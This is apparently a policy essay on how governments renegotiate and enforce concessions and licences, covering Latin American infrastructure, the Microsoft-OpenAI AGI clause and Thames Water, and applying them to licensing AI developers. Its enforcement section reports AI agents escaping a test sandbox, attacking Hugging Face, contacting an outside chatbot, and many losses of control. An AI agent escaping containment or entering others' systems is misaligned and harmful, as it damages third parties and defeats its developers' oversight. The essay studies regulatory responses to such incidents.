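The largest body of evidence comes from Latin America, where governments handed hundreds of roads, ports and water systems to private companies in the 1990s. In *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions* (2004), the World Bank economist J. Luis Guasch examined more than 1,000 concessions. He counted as renegotiations only substantial changes that the contract had not provided for, so his figures exclude routine price adjustments.

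| Sector | Share renegotiated | Average time to the first renegotiation |
|---|---|---|
| All sectors | 30% | 2.2 years |
| Electricity | 10% | 2.3 years |
| Transport | 55% | 3.1 years |
| Water and sewerage | 74% | 1.6 years |

These contracts often ran for twenty or thirty years. Companies requested 61 per cent of the renegotiations, governments requested 26 per cent, and both sides requested the rest. The results mostly favoured the companies. In 69 per cent of cases the government let the company delay its investments, and in 62 per cent it reduced what the company had to invest. Prices to customers rose in 62 per cent of cases and fell in 19 per cent.

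Seventeen per cent of concessions were renegotiated where a regulator existed at the time of the award, compared with 61 per cent where none did. This comparison exaggerates what regulators achieve, because regulators were more common in some industries than in others. *Renegotiation of concession contracts in Latin America* (Guasch, Laffont and Straub, 2008) dealt with part of that problem by studying only water and transport. It used a statistical model of 307 concessions awarded between 1989 and 2000 to separate the effect of a regulator from the effects of the contract and the economy. A regulator still made company-led renegotiation less likely, and fixed price caps made it more likely.

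*Corruption and Concession Renegotiations*, which uses much the same data, finds that companies in more corrupt countries reopened their contracts more often, while governments there did so less often. A government that rarely reopens contracts is therefore not always well behaved.

In 2018 the Global Infrastructure Hub, a body set up by the G20, found that governments and companies had renegotiated about a third of the public-private projects it examined worldwide, and a larger share of those in Latin America.

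The problem seems to have been milder in American cable television, the industry that had worried Williamson. In *Cable Franchise Renewals* (1989), Mark Zupan compared the terms that companies accepted at renewal with the terms of new franchises, and found little sign that existing companies used their position to get a better deal. Although cities had replaced the company in only seven of more than 3,000 renewals, Zupan's result suggests that companies behaved fairly well, perhaps because the large ones wanted to win franchises elsewhere.

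Robin Prager studied how cable companies behaved after winning a franchise in *Firm Behavior in Franchise Monopoly Markets* (1990). She found that some acted opportunistically, and that concern for their reputation helped to restrain them. This can be reconciled with the study of renewals, because a company behaves best when it is about to ask for a renewal, and a study of renewals will miss much of what happened in between. For AI, reputation is a weak safeguard if a developer expects to win a large share of the market once and keep it, because it has few later auctions to lose.

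### How an exaggerated promise wins

Suppose a government wants a developer to run an AI service for its hospitals, and will choose the company that offers the strongest safety duties. An honest company offers duties that would cost it $80 million a year and intends to meet them. A rival offers duties that would cost $100 million, but sees a 70 per cent chance that the government will later cut them to $40 million. The rival therefore expects to pay:

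0.7 × $40 million + 0.3 × $100 million = $58 million

The rival wins on its promises and expects to spend $22 million less than the honest company would have, so it can also offer a lower price. If the government grants the relief, the public gets duties worth $40 million, half of what the honest company would have delivered.

The rival's expected cost falls below $80 million once the chance of relief passes one in three, well short of 70 per cent. The rival may be sincere, since a company that believes the duties are excessive will make the same calculation. The government tends to pick the bidder most confident of escaping its promises. Guasch's figures fit this, because 46 per cent of the concessions awarded by competitive bidding were renegotiated, compared with 8 per cent of those negotiated directly with one company. Direct negotiation isn't necessarily better, though, because a company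 that got generous terms at the start has less to ask for later.

### Microsoft, OpenAI and the AGI clause

The best-documented renegotiation in AI is between two private companies, Microsoft and OpenAI. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for its research. Microsoft's commercial rights would end once OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. That definition is too vague to decide when a contract worth billions should end.

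*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the later versions of the clause. A 2023 agreement reportedly added a financial test, under which OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could earn its early investors about $100 billion in profit. Profit is easier to measure, but it has little to do with intelligence. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft feared it would do so too early.

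By 2025 OpenAI wanted Microsoft's support to restructure as a more conventional company. The talks became hostile. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Executives Discussed Accusing Microsoft of Anticompetitive Behavior* describes a report that OpenAI's executives had considered asking the federal government to review the contract. In the deal that OpenAI (2025) announced that October, Microsoft backed the restructuring and received about 27 per cent of the new company. Its rights to OpenAI's models and products would now last until 2032, even if AGI came first. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft would keep its share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel did so. OpenAI gained more freedom to work with other companies and agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

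On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the definition of AGI and the process for recognising it were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). Two months later, they revised their deal and removed the AGI clause. OpenAI had made a $50 billion arrangement with Amazon, and Microsoft had been considering legal action over it, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026). Under the terms that Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April, OpenAI may sell its products through any cloud provider, and Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence until 2032. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft run until 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", up to a total cap. Mint's *OpenAI and Microsoft cap revenue-sharing payments at $38 billion* takes its figure for the cap from a single unnamed source. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told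 reporters that it had given up exclusivity "in return for certainty".

Each time, the company that needed the other's consent got it by changing an older promise. In 2025 OpenAI needed support for its restructuring, and in 2026 it needed freedom to sell through Amazon. With a public licence, either the government or the company can be the one that needs something from the other, as Ohio's railways did when they merged and Britain did when it borrowed from the Bank of England in wartime.

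The AGI clause also shows the risk of having a duty begin at a point that nobody can identify, because whoever gets to announce that point can use that power in negotiations. The expert panel was a sensible fix, but within six months the companies preferred fixed dates. Fixed dates work for sharing revenue, but a safety duty has to depend on what the model can do.

Microsoft and OpenAI were free to trade their own rights, and both seem to have gained overall. But the original clause also had a public purpose, at least according to OpenAI. It would have kept AGI out of a commercial licence so that OpenAI's nonprofit could use it for everyone's benefit. Nobody outside the two companies had a say when they dropped the clause. A regulator and a developer could trade away a safety duty in the same way, so a third party needs a right to object.

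### "Our rivals don't have to do this"

A licensed developer will often ask for relief from its conditions because its rivals face fewer duties. The complaint can be true, and Anthropic made a similar argument when it dropped its pledge to pause. If a careful developer loses its customers to a careless one, its strict conditions no longer protect many people.

The regulator should first check whether the duty causes the disadvantage. If a developer earns $20 billion a year, a testing programme that costs $100 million a year takes 0.5 per cent of its revenue. Customers are unlikely to leave over that. A three-month delay to every release would be more serious when rivals release new models every few months.

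A statute that binds everyone who sells to the state's residents can remove much of the disadvantage, but it doesn't cover sales to customers abroad or research that a foreign rival does in its own country. Even so, if every regulator lets its own developer match the least constrained rival, the most permissive country sets the standard for all of them.

OpenAI's 2025 safety framework set some sensible limits on its clause about relaxing requirements in response to rivals. Before doing so, the company said it would confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. But OpenAI would judge all of this itself, which is a weakness. A licence could use the same tests but have the regulator judge whether they are met,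 and it could end the relaxation when the rival comes under similar rules.

### Thames Water asks for leniency

Thames Water supplies about 16 million people in and around London and owes about £20 billion. In May 2025 its regulator, Ofwat, fined it £123 million over its handling of sewage and its dividends. Soon afterwards an investor pulled out of a planned rescue, and a group of the company's lenders offered to take it over.

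The lenders wanted easier rules in return. According to The Independent's *Creditors table £17bn plan for Thames Water but call for regulatory leniency*, they asked for new performance targets and "realistic levels of compliance", and warned that pollution and customer service would probably get worse without a "regulatory reset". City AM's *Thames Water lenders offer £17bn plan, push Ofwat for ‘regulatory reset’* reports that they also wanted Ofwat to forgive past fines.

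There is a fair case for some leniency, because a fine goes to the Treasury and leaves a nearly bankrupt company with less money to mend its sewers. In 2026 Ofwat was reportedly planning to accept "undertakings" from Thames Water until 2030 instead of imposing new penalties, so that the company would spend the money on fixing the causes of its breaches. City AM's *Thames Water could dodge fines under controversial new Ofwat deal* reports that Ofwat and Thames were also renegotiating pollution and leakage targets that Ofwat had set only a year before. Critics called this a "regulatory holiday". Much of the trouble came from Thames's own debts, and a water company that had borrowed carefully and met its targets would get no comparable relief.

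The lenders presented a "best and final" offer in early 2026. Reuters' *UK's Ofwat board split over approval for Thames Water rescue deal* (2026) cites a report that Ofwat's board could not agree whether to accept it. In June the environment secretary, Emma Reynolds, said the plan did not do enough for customers or the environment. In September a parliamentary committee called on the government to abandon the plan, according to London Loves Business' *Thames Water pushes back £12bn of debt*.

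The lenders then made a better final offer. LBC's *Thames Water creditors submit final £10bn rescue plan to get Government backing* reports that they raised the share of debt they would write off from 30 to 40 per cent, increased a fund for fixing the company's problems from £858 million to £1.47 billion, and offered the government a golden share. In exchange, Ofwat would still waive some penalties for a time. Ofwat was reviewing the new plan in late 2026 and had not approved it.

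So refusing added at least £612 million to the fund, though nobody yet knows how much of it will be spent on the rivers. The government could refuse because British law has a special administration regime, a form of insolvency that keeps the water running while someone else takes charge. The lenders would probably lose heavily under it. A government that relied on an AI developer would need something similar, such as a manager with legal access to the model, the data centre and the engineers. Without that, a developer could also make several offers it called final, and the government would have to accept one.

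### Five safeguards

The bidding example gives a rough way to compare safeguards. The honest company's cost is still $80 million a year, and the licence now lasts ten years. The table shows the average amount the rival expects to pay each year if the relief begins as soon as the rules allow.

| Safeguard | Rival's expected cost | Who has the lower cost? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $58 million | The rival |
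| No relief for the first three years | $70.6 million | The rival |
| No relief for the first five years | $79 million | The rival, narrowly |
| Independent review that cuts the chance of relief from 70 to 30 per cent | $82 million | The honest company |
| The rival gives back half of what it saves | $79 million | The rival, narrowly |
| A three-year freeze, and the rival gives back half of what it saves | $85.3 million | The honest company |
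| The rival gives back everything it saves | $100 million | The honest company |

**An early freeze** would have blocked many of the Latin American requests, since the first renegotiation came after about two years on average. On its own, a freeze has to last more than half the licence to protect the honest bidder in this example, and five years is a very long time in AI. The freeze should therefore block only relief that lowers protection, while still allowing stricter duties and equally good replacement tests.

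**Published requests** let outsiders check a developer's claims. Londoners learned about much of the Thames negotiation from newspapers that quoted people close to the talks. The 28-day notice of a proposed change should include the developer's request, evidence and estimated savings, and should appear before any meeting to agree terms. It would have to leave out details that could help someone attack a model. Developers would object that a public request might alarm their investors, but a company should expect to be questioned when it asks to spend $60 million less on safety.

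**Independent review** takes the decision away from the people who depend most on the service. Chile's government had repeatedly negotiated extra work with companies that already held its motorway concessions. A 2010 law created a technical panel to examine disputes, required competitive tenders for larger additions, and limited what a company could gain from a change. Engel, Fischer and Galetovic, who designed the revenue-based toll-road licence, found that the cost of renegotiations fell sharply afterwards. Independent review will work less well for AI if the only qualified reviewers are people who used to work for the developers or hope to work for them.

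A rule that the developer must make **no net gain** from a change removes its reason to make an exploitative request, but still allows repairs to the conditions. If a change saves the developer $60 million, the developer has to give up something worth $60 million. It should have to spend that money on protection of the same kind, such as better security for the model weights, because a rich developer that could pay in cash could buy its way out of any safety duty. The regulator must also check that the developer wasn't going to spend the money anyway. The lenders' £1.47 billion fund for Thames Water raises this question, because the money would improve a business they would then own.

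As the one exception, a developer that finds a cheaper way to give the same protection should keep part of the saving, or it will have no reason to look for cheaper ways.

**A right for rivals to object** helps expose implausible claims of unexpected cost, because the losing bidders have priced the same duties. European Union law already protects rivals in this way: a public authority that wants to make a substantial change to a large concession after awarding it generally has to hold a new competition, and a rival can go to court if it doesn't. A change is substantial if, for instance, the new terms would have let another bidder win.

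In *Contestable Licensing*, Neeman and Orosel (2004) model a company that keeps an exclusive licence only until another firm offers to pay more for it. They show that this can produce efficient results even when nobody can prove the quality of the service in court. An AI regulator would have to judge challengers by their safety records as well as their bids, and the hospitals would need to be able to switch. A licence could use a smaller part of this idea by letting the regulator ask a developer's rivals, when the developer requests a lighter duty, whether any of them would take over the service on the original terms. If a rival agreed and showed that it was able to, that would disprove the developer's claim that nobody could meet those terms.

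But rivals that hold similar licences may support the request and then ask for the same relief themselves. The public body that can appeal on behalf of users should therefore also be able to object, and should have enough money to hire its own engineers.

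## Enforcing the conditions, with the OpenAI agreements of 2025 as a test

A testing duty that the regulator has refused to weaken is still ineffective if the developer skips the tests and nobody notices or responds. The state has to know what the developer is doing. It also needs penalties for small breaches as well as large ones, and a final sanction that it would really use.

### Finding out about a breach

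In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. California sued OpenAI over this in November. According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned what its agents had done only when Hugging Face told it, days later. If so, a duty to report incidents would not have helped during those days, because OpenAI didn't yet know about the attack.

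A licence can require good alarms, though, and an inspector can test them by staging an escape. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports the complaint's account of an episode on 20 September, in which an agent got out of its sandbox (an isolated testing environment) during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours until human reviewers intervened. The episode suggests requiring that a detected escape stop the run within five minutes, which an inspector could easily check.

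The developer also has to tell the regulator about the incidents it does notice. According to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 losses of control by the time of the lawsuit, but had told state investigators about more than 80. Some of those it hadn't made public may have been minor, and a loss of control isn't the same as a successful attack. A licence should still require the developer to report them all to the regulator, so that the developer isn't the only one deciding which incidents matter.

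*California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has dealt constructively with the attorney general, and no court has decided who is right. European competition law has a useful tool for such disputes. The European Commission can charge a company up to 5 per cent of its average daily sales for each day it withholds information that the Commission has formally demanded.

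Heavy penalties can also discourage honesty. OpenAI's own figure of 80 incidents featured prominently in the case against it, and other developers will have noticed. In American aviation, pilots who report an unintentional mistake to a confidential scheme within ten days usually avoid a penalty. An AI licence could reduce the penalty for reported incidents instead of waiving it. For example, a reported incident might cost the developer at most $1 million and a hidden one $50 million. If the regulator discovers one hidden incident in ten, hiding an incident costs $5 million on average, so reporting it is cheaper.

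### From a warning to revocation

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite described good enforcement as a pyramid. The regulator starts with persuasion and moves to heavier sanctions only if the company resists. Most cases end near the bottom because the company knows heavier sanctions could follow. The table applies the pyramid to a developer whose models run in a country's hospitals.

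| Step | Example | Effect on the hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | The regulator gives the developer 14 days to run a test it skipped | None |
| Fine | The developer pays for each day it withholds its test results | None, unless it raises its prices |
| Loss of a bond | The regulator keeps part of a deposit that the developer paid at the start | None |
| Monitor | An outsider works inside the company and reports to the regulator | None |
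| Halt to one model | The developer withdraws its newest model or stops training the next one | They go back to an older model or wait for a better one |
| Temporary manager | A court puts someone else in charge of the developer's essential services | Small if the engineers stay, large if they leave |
| Revocation | The developer must stop all licensed work | Severe, unless they have a second supplier |

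The regulator must be able to skip steps, because a warning is a poor response to a developer that is about to publish the weights of a dangerous model.

Revoking a licence, like repealing a charter, becomes harder as more people depend on the developer. Suppose a breach exposes the public to $1 billion of expected harm, and shutting down all the developer's models would cost the country $20 billion. The developer can see that revocation would do more damage than the breach, so it won't take the threat seriously. If withdrawing only the newest model for two weeks would cost the country $200 million, the developer has good reason to believe the regulator would do it.

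For example, the British bank HSBC admitted in 2012 that its weak controls had let drug cartels launder at least $881 million. A criminal conviction could have led to the bank losing its licence to operate in the United States, and British officials warned that a prosecution might disturb the financial system. American prosecutors settled for $1.9 billion, promises of reform and a monitor for five years. This was a serious penalty, but it did not threaten the bank's existence as a conviction would have.

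### Bonds, halts, monitors and managers

A bond is money that a developer deposits, or that an insurer guarantees, before the developer starts work. American coal companies generally have to post one before they mine, so that the state can restore the land if they don't. An AI licence could require a bond of $500 million and list what the regulator may keep, such as $5 million for a missed test and $100 million for hiding a model's escape. The developer would then have to go to court to get the money back, whereas with a fine the state has to go to court to collect it.

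Some states let large coal companies promise to pay instead of posting a deposit, and three of the biggest went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. An AI bond should therefore be cash or a third party's guarantee. The developer should also have to top it up after each deduction. Even $500 million would cover only a small part of the damage from a catastrophe, so a bond works best for enforcing duties meant to prevent one.

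Halting one model costs the developer much more than most fines. A model that earns $5 billion a year loses about $410 million in revenue over 30 days. The regulator's power to halt a model has to cover training and internal use as well as release. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face attack mainly involved an internal research model with reduced safeguards, so a regulator that could only stop releases would have had no release to stop. In August 2026 a group of state attorneys general called on OpenAI to stop the testing that led to the attack until it could show that the testing was safe, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. If OpenAI had held a licence with this broader power, a regulator could have ordered it to stop the testing.

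A monitor inside the company can tell the regulator whether a promised reform is happening. The public may see very little of what the monitor finds, though. In 2017 an appeals court ruled that the public had no right to read the HSBC monitor's report. An AI licence should therefore require a published summary. The developer should pay for the monitor, but the regulator should choose who it is, because a monitor who hopes for more work from the developer has a reason to be lenient.

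Appointing a temporary manager comes closest to a final sanction that a state could use against a company whose service it depends on, because the owners lose control while the service continues. Britain was able to turn down Thames Water's lenders because it had this fallback. An AI company would be harder to take over than a water company because it depends heavily on a few hundred specialists. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. A court-appointed manager could easily face the same threat.

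The manager's job should therefore be narrow. It could be to keep the existing models running safely, pause new training, and return the company or sell it within a year. Large American banks already have to write plans for their own orderly failure. A frontier developer could write a similar plan and rehearse it once a year by having a small outside team run one of its services.

### How large a fine has to be

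Reuters reported in August 2026, citing a single source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. That figure is unaudited, and it scales a recent period's sales up to a year, so it is not what the company earned in any actual year. Revenue at that rate would be about $5.4 billion a month, or $124,000 a minute.

| Maximum penalty | Amount | Time needed to earn it at $65 billion a year |
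|---|---|---|
| California's Unfair Competition Law, per violation | $2,500 | 1.2 seconds |
| Florida's consumer protection law, per violation | $10,000 | 5 seconds |
| California's frontier AI law (SB 53), per violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| New York's RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| New York's RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | 24 minutes |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual sales, or €15 million if that is higher | 11 days |

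The Florida figure comes from a lawsuit against OpenAI described in PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). New York's legislature first passed a bill with maximums ten times higher, and the governor negotiated them down before the act could take effect.

Three per cent of $65 billion is about $2 billion, but the EU's ceiling on fines depends on sales in the previous financial year. If a company sold $10 billion of services last year and now sells at a rate of $65 billion a year, the ceiling is only $300 million. For a company growing that fast, it would be better to base the ceiling on current sales.

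The best measure of whether a fine will work is what the developer gains from the breach, not its revenue, because the developer weighs the fine against that gain. Suppose a developer saves $60 million a year by cutting its safety tests, and the regulator catches one such breach in four. The fine has to exceed $240 million to make the breach unprofitable on average. With a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, the regulator would need to prove more than 240 separate violations. If it caught nine breaches in ten, a fine of $67 million would be enough. This is a good reason to fund inspectors before arguing about maximum fines.

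Large fines also have limits. A company that expects to be worth trillions if it builds the next model first may accept a $2 billion fine, so a halt works better in that case. A company that has caused a catastrophe may be unable to pay for the damage, so it makes more sense to punish companies for skipping a required test than to wait for a disaster.

### Why the OpenAI agreements are not licences

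No American government has yet negotiated a full licence with a frontier developer. The closest thing is the pair of agreements OpenAI made with California and Delaware in October 2025.

OpenAI needed both states to accept its restructuring, though it did not need their permission to train or release a model. It had started in 2015 as a nonprofit incorporated in Delaware, and state attorneys general supervise nonprofits to make sure they use their assets for their stated purpose. OpenAI's purpose was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the attorney general therefore represented "all of humanity" as the beneficiary.

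This gave the two states bargaining power for about a year. *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (The San Francisco Standard, September 2025) noted that they could complicate or perhaps stop the plan. OpenAI had first proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business. After the attorneys general pressed it, OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would control the business, which would become a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit.

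But the approval was a single event. OpenAI got what it wanted when the restructuring went ahead, while its duties continued. The states never granted OpenAI permission to release models, so they can't suspend that permission if it breaks its promises.

### What OpenAI signed

The California Department of Justice (2025) set out the conditions in a six-page memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, dated 27 October. The table lists its main terms.

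| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Control | The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them, as long as it holds a special class of shares. It may give up those shares |
| Safety decisions | On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' profits |
| Safety committee | A committee of the nonprofit's board can require safeguards, and can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it |
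| Separate directors | The committee's chair does not sit on the company's board, and within a year at least one more current director must sit only on the nonprofit's |
| Meetings | Senior company staff are available to the attorney general every quarter, and members of one of the nonprofit's committees twice a year |
| Public reports | The company reports on progress toward its mission at least once a year |
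| Notice | The attorney general gets 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company, weaker rights for the special shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California |
| Duration | No end date. The agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing |
| Amendment | No procedure |
| Remedies | Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum sets no fines |

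A committee of OpenAI's directors has the power to halt a release. The attorney general can't use that power, and the memorandum doesn't specify when the committee must. The committee had held this authority since 2024, so the memorandum mostly prevented OpenAI from moving it to the company's board. OpenAI must give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, but the clause sets no minimum notice period.

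If OpenAI missed a quarterly meeting, the state could ask a judge to order it to attend. The state would struggle to claim damages, since nobody can say how much money the public loses from a missed meeting. Fixed penalties would have avoided this problem. If OpenAI had given the state false information, the attorney general could argue that his promise not to object no longer held, because he made it on condition that he had the material facts. But it would be very hard to undo a restructuring after investors had put in billions of dollars.

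The termination clause is stronger. OpenAI can't end the agreement on its own, and the clause sets no expiry date for the company's duties. However, a future attorney general could agree with OpenAI to end or rewrite the deal without notifying anyone else. A right to object would prevent this kind of private renegotiation.

OpenAI's commitment to stay in California was also weaker than its public announcement suggested. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a commitment that OpenAI would "remain right here in California". The memorandum promises a California headquarters, but makes this subject to the boards' other legal duties and to the nonprofit's ability to advance its mission. OpenAI can therefore leave if its directors have a good enough reason and give the state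 three weeks' notice, as the notice clause requires.

### The first year

OpenAI met the clearest deadline about six weeks early. On 9 September 2026 it appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, as the second director to sit only on the nonprofit's board. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreements' first year, calls this the bare minimum, because the other nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors, including the two who joined in July 2026, also sit on the company's board. That is a fair criticism of what the states asked for, but OpenAI did what it had promised.

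The *OpenAI Report Card* claims that the memorandum requires the nonprofit to staff and fund its safety committee properly, but the text contains no such duty. That omission matters more than the critics' mistake, because a committee of part-time directors needs its own staff to know when to stop a release.

Months earlier, in May 2026, one of the critics, Economic Security California, had urged Bonta to revisit the agreement before OpenAI sold shares to the public. The advocacy group, part of a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI, warned that the unsettled questions about OpenAI's nonprofit status were a liability for investors too.

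After the July attack, the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) sent OpenAI a subpoena under the state's law against deceptive trade practices. California served one at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, reported on 2 November that Delaware had done the same. California and Delaware had to use these powers even though OpenAI had promised one of them regular meetings with "timely information about its operations". That promise gives an official a reason to ask questions, but unlike a subpoena it doesn't list the documents OpenAI must hand over.

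OpenAI describes its year more favourably. In an August report, it called the attack a "warning shot" and described stricter isolation and monitoring for its tests. In September it published a framework for disclosing incidents. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri says in Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* that the company has worked openly to understand what went wrong, and that California is singling it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He has a point about the other labs, since Anthropic's models have also broken into outside systems, but OpenAI can expect extra scrutiny because it signed special promises about safety.

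### What California sued over

Bonta filed the lawsuit on 16 November 2026. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that it was the first by a state over the cyberattacks. The suit makes two claims, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The first, under the state's Unfair Competition Law, is that OpenAI misled the public about its safety and let its agents enter other people's systems. The second is that the unsafe testing is a public nuisance, a very old kind of claim against conduct that endangers a whole community.

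Neither claim is for breach of the memorandum. California is suing under general laws that it could use against a company that had never signed anything, as Florida did in June. California also did not base a claim on its own frontier AI law, which reportedly did not cover the attack.

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI may not have broken the memorandum, which contains no promise to contain test agents or report every escape. Its safety clauses govern who makes decisions and what they may consider. To enforce them, the state would have to prove that directors had weighed profits in a safety decision, which is much harder than showing that agents broke into a computer. General law also offers penalties, which the memorandum does not. Bonta's choice therefore shows that the memorandum did not cover the most serious safety failure of its first year, though it doesn't prove that the memorandum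 is worthless.

The memorandum did rightly preserve all the attorney general's other legal rights, and it states that it doesn't affect any other litigation. A government that had promised not to sue in return for OpenAI's cooperation would have had no case in November.

The penalties could be tiny or large, depending on how a court counts violations. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. Counting 80 incidents against two defendants would give $400,000. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents, and counting each one would bring the total to $88 million. Penalties for misleading statements can add up faster, because a court may count every copy. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 per violation.

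The other remedies may matter more. California also wants the court to make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct and to order it to make its testing safe. The testing order would be a public condition on how a frontier developer works, and OpenAI could be held in contempt of court for disobeying it. A settlement could go further by adding the monitor and fixed penalties that the memorandum lacks. The claims are still unproven, and a judge may decide that a law written for polluted rivers and blocked roads is poorly suited to software.

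The lawsuit is also encouraging because California sued OpenAI despite depending on it for money. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that investment in AI, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. But a state can more easily risk losing revenue than losing software that a hospital relies on, and California has not asked a court to shut OpenAI down.

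General law also lets other people act if the attorney general doesn't, but the memorandum gives no outsider a right to enforce it. *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (Atkins, 2026) reports that a public interest law group sued OpenAI in September over the attack, seven weeks before the state did.

### Would the agreements last?

The agreements should cope fairly well with new technology, because they concern who decides and contain no compute threshold that could go out of date. The safety committee can act on "models or AI systems", which will cover most of what OpenAI might build. But the agreements set no minimum standard, so OpenAI could hold every meeting on time and remain in full compliance even if the committee stopped keeping up with new dangers.

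They do much worse when bargaining strength shifts. Delaware's review of the restructuring lasted 384 days, during which OpenAI needed an answer. If the nonprofit now decides to let someone else take control of the company, California's attorney general gets 21 days' notice. He can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense and demand more information, and the 21 days don't begin until the notice is complete. But the memorandum gives him no veto. To stop the deal, he would have to persuade a judge under charity law, probably within a few weeks.

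**A public share offering** requires notice only if it also changes who controls the company or weakens the nonprofit's rights. It would have some advantages for the public. A listed company has to disclose serious risks and lawsuits, and investors can sue if it misleads them. The company's certificate of incorporation requires directors to ignore profits in safety decisions. New shareholders would buy their shares subject to that rule, so one who objected to a delayed release would have a weak case.

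Yet nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors would also be running a listed company, whose share price would fall whenever they held back a profitable model. The 21-day list doesn't include changes to the safety rule itself. Delaware's right to advance notice of significant governance changes might cover them, but the state would again get only notice.

**A change of control** could remove the conditions. The nonprofit's power depends on its special shares, which it may give up. The memorandum binds the nonprofit and its subsidiaries, so a buyer that took the company out of the nonprofit's control could argue that the company was no longer bound. The notice duty has the same gap, because it applies when the nonprofit is about to consent to something, and a nonprofit without the shares may have nothing to consent to. A clause requiring any buyer to accept the same duties before the sale closed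 would fix this.

**A move out of state** would threaten enforcement less than it might seem. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI's executives had discussed leaving California if the review went badly, but the company denied any such plan. If OpenAI moved to Texas, the memorandum would stay in force, and the company has already accepted the authority of the San Francisco court. California could still apply its consumer law to anything OpenAI sold in California. The state would lose jobs and tax revenue, which may be why Bonta wanted the promise to stay. A move abroad would be more serious, because a Californian judge can't easily enforce an order against people and computers in another country.

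A new attorney general would inherit the agreement, because Bonta entered into it on behalf of the people of California. But he or she could skip the meetings, ignore the notices and never go to court, and oversight would lapse without OpenAI breaching the agreement. Congress could also weaken the states' position by overriding their AI laws. Depending on its wording, such a law might leave charity and consumer law intact, in which case California would again be left with its oldest and most general rules.
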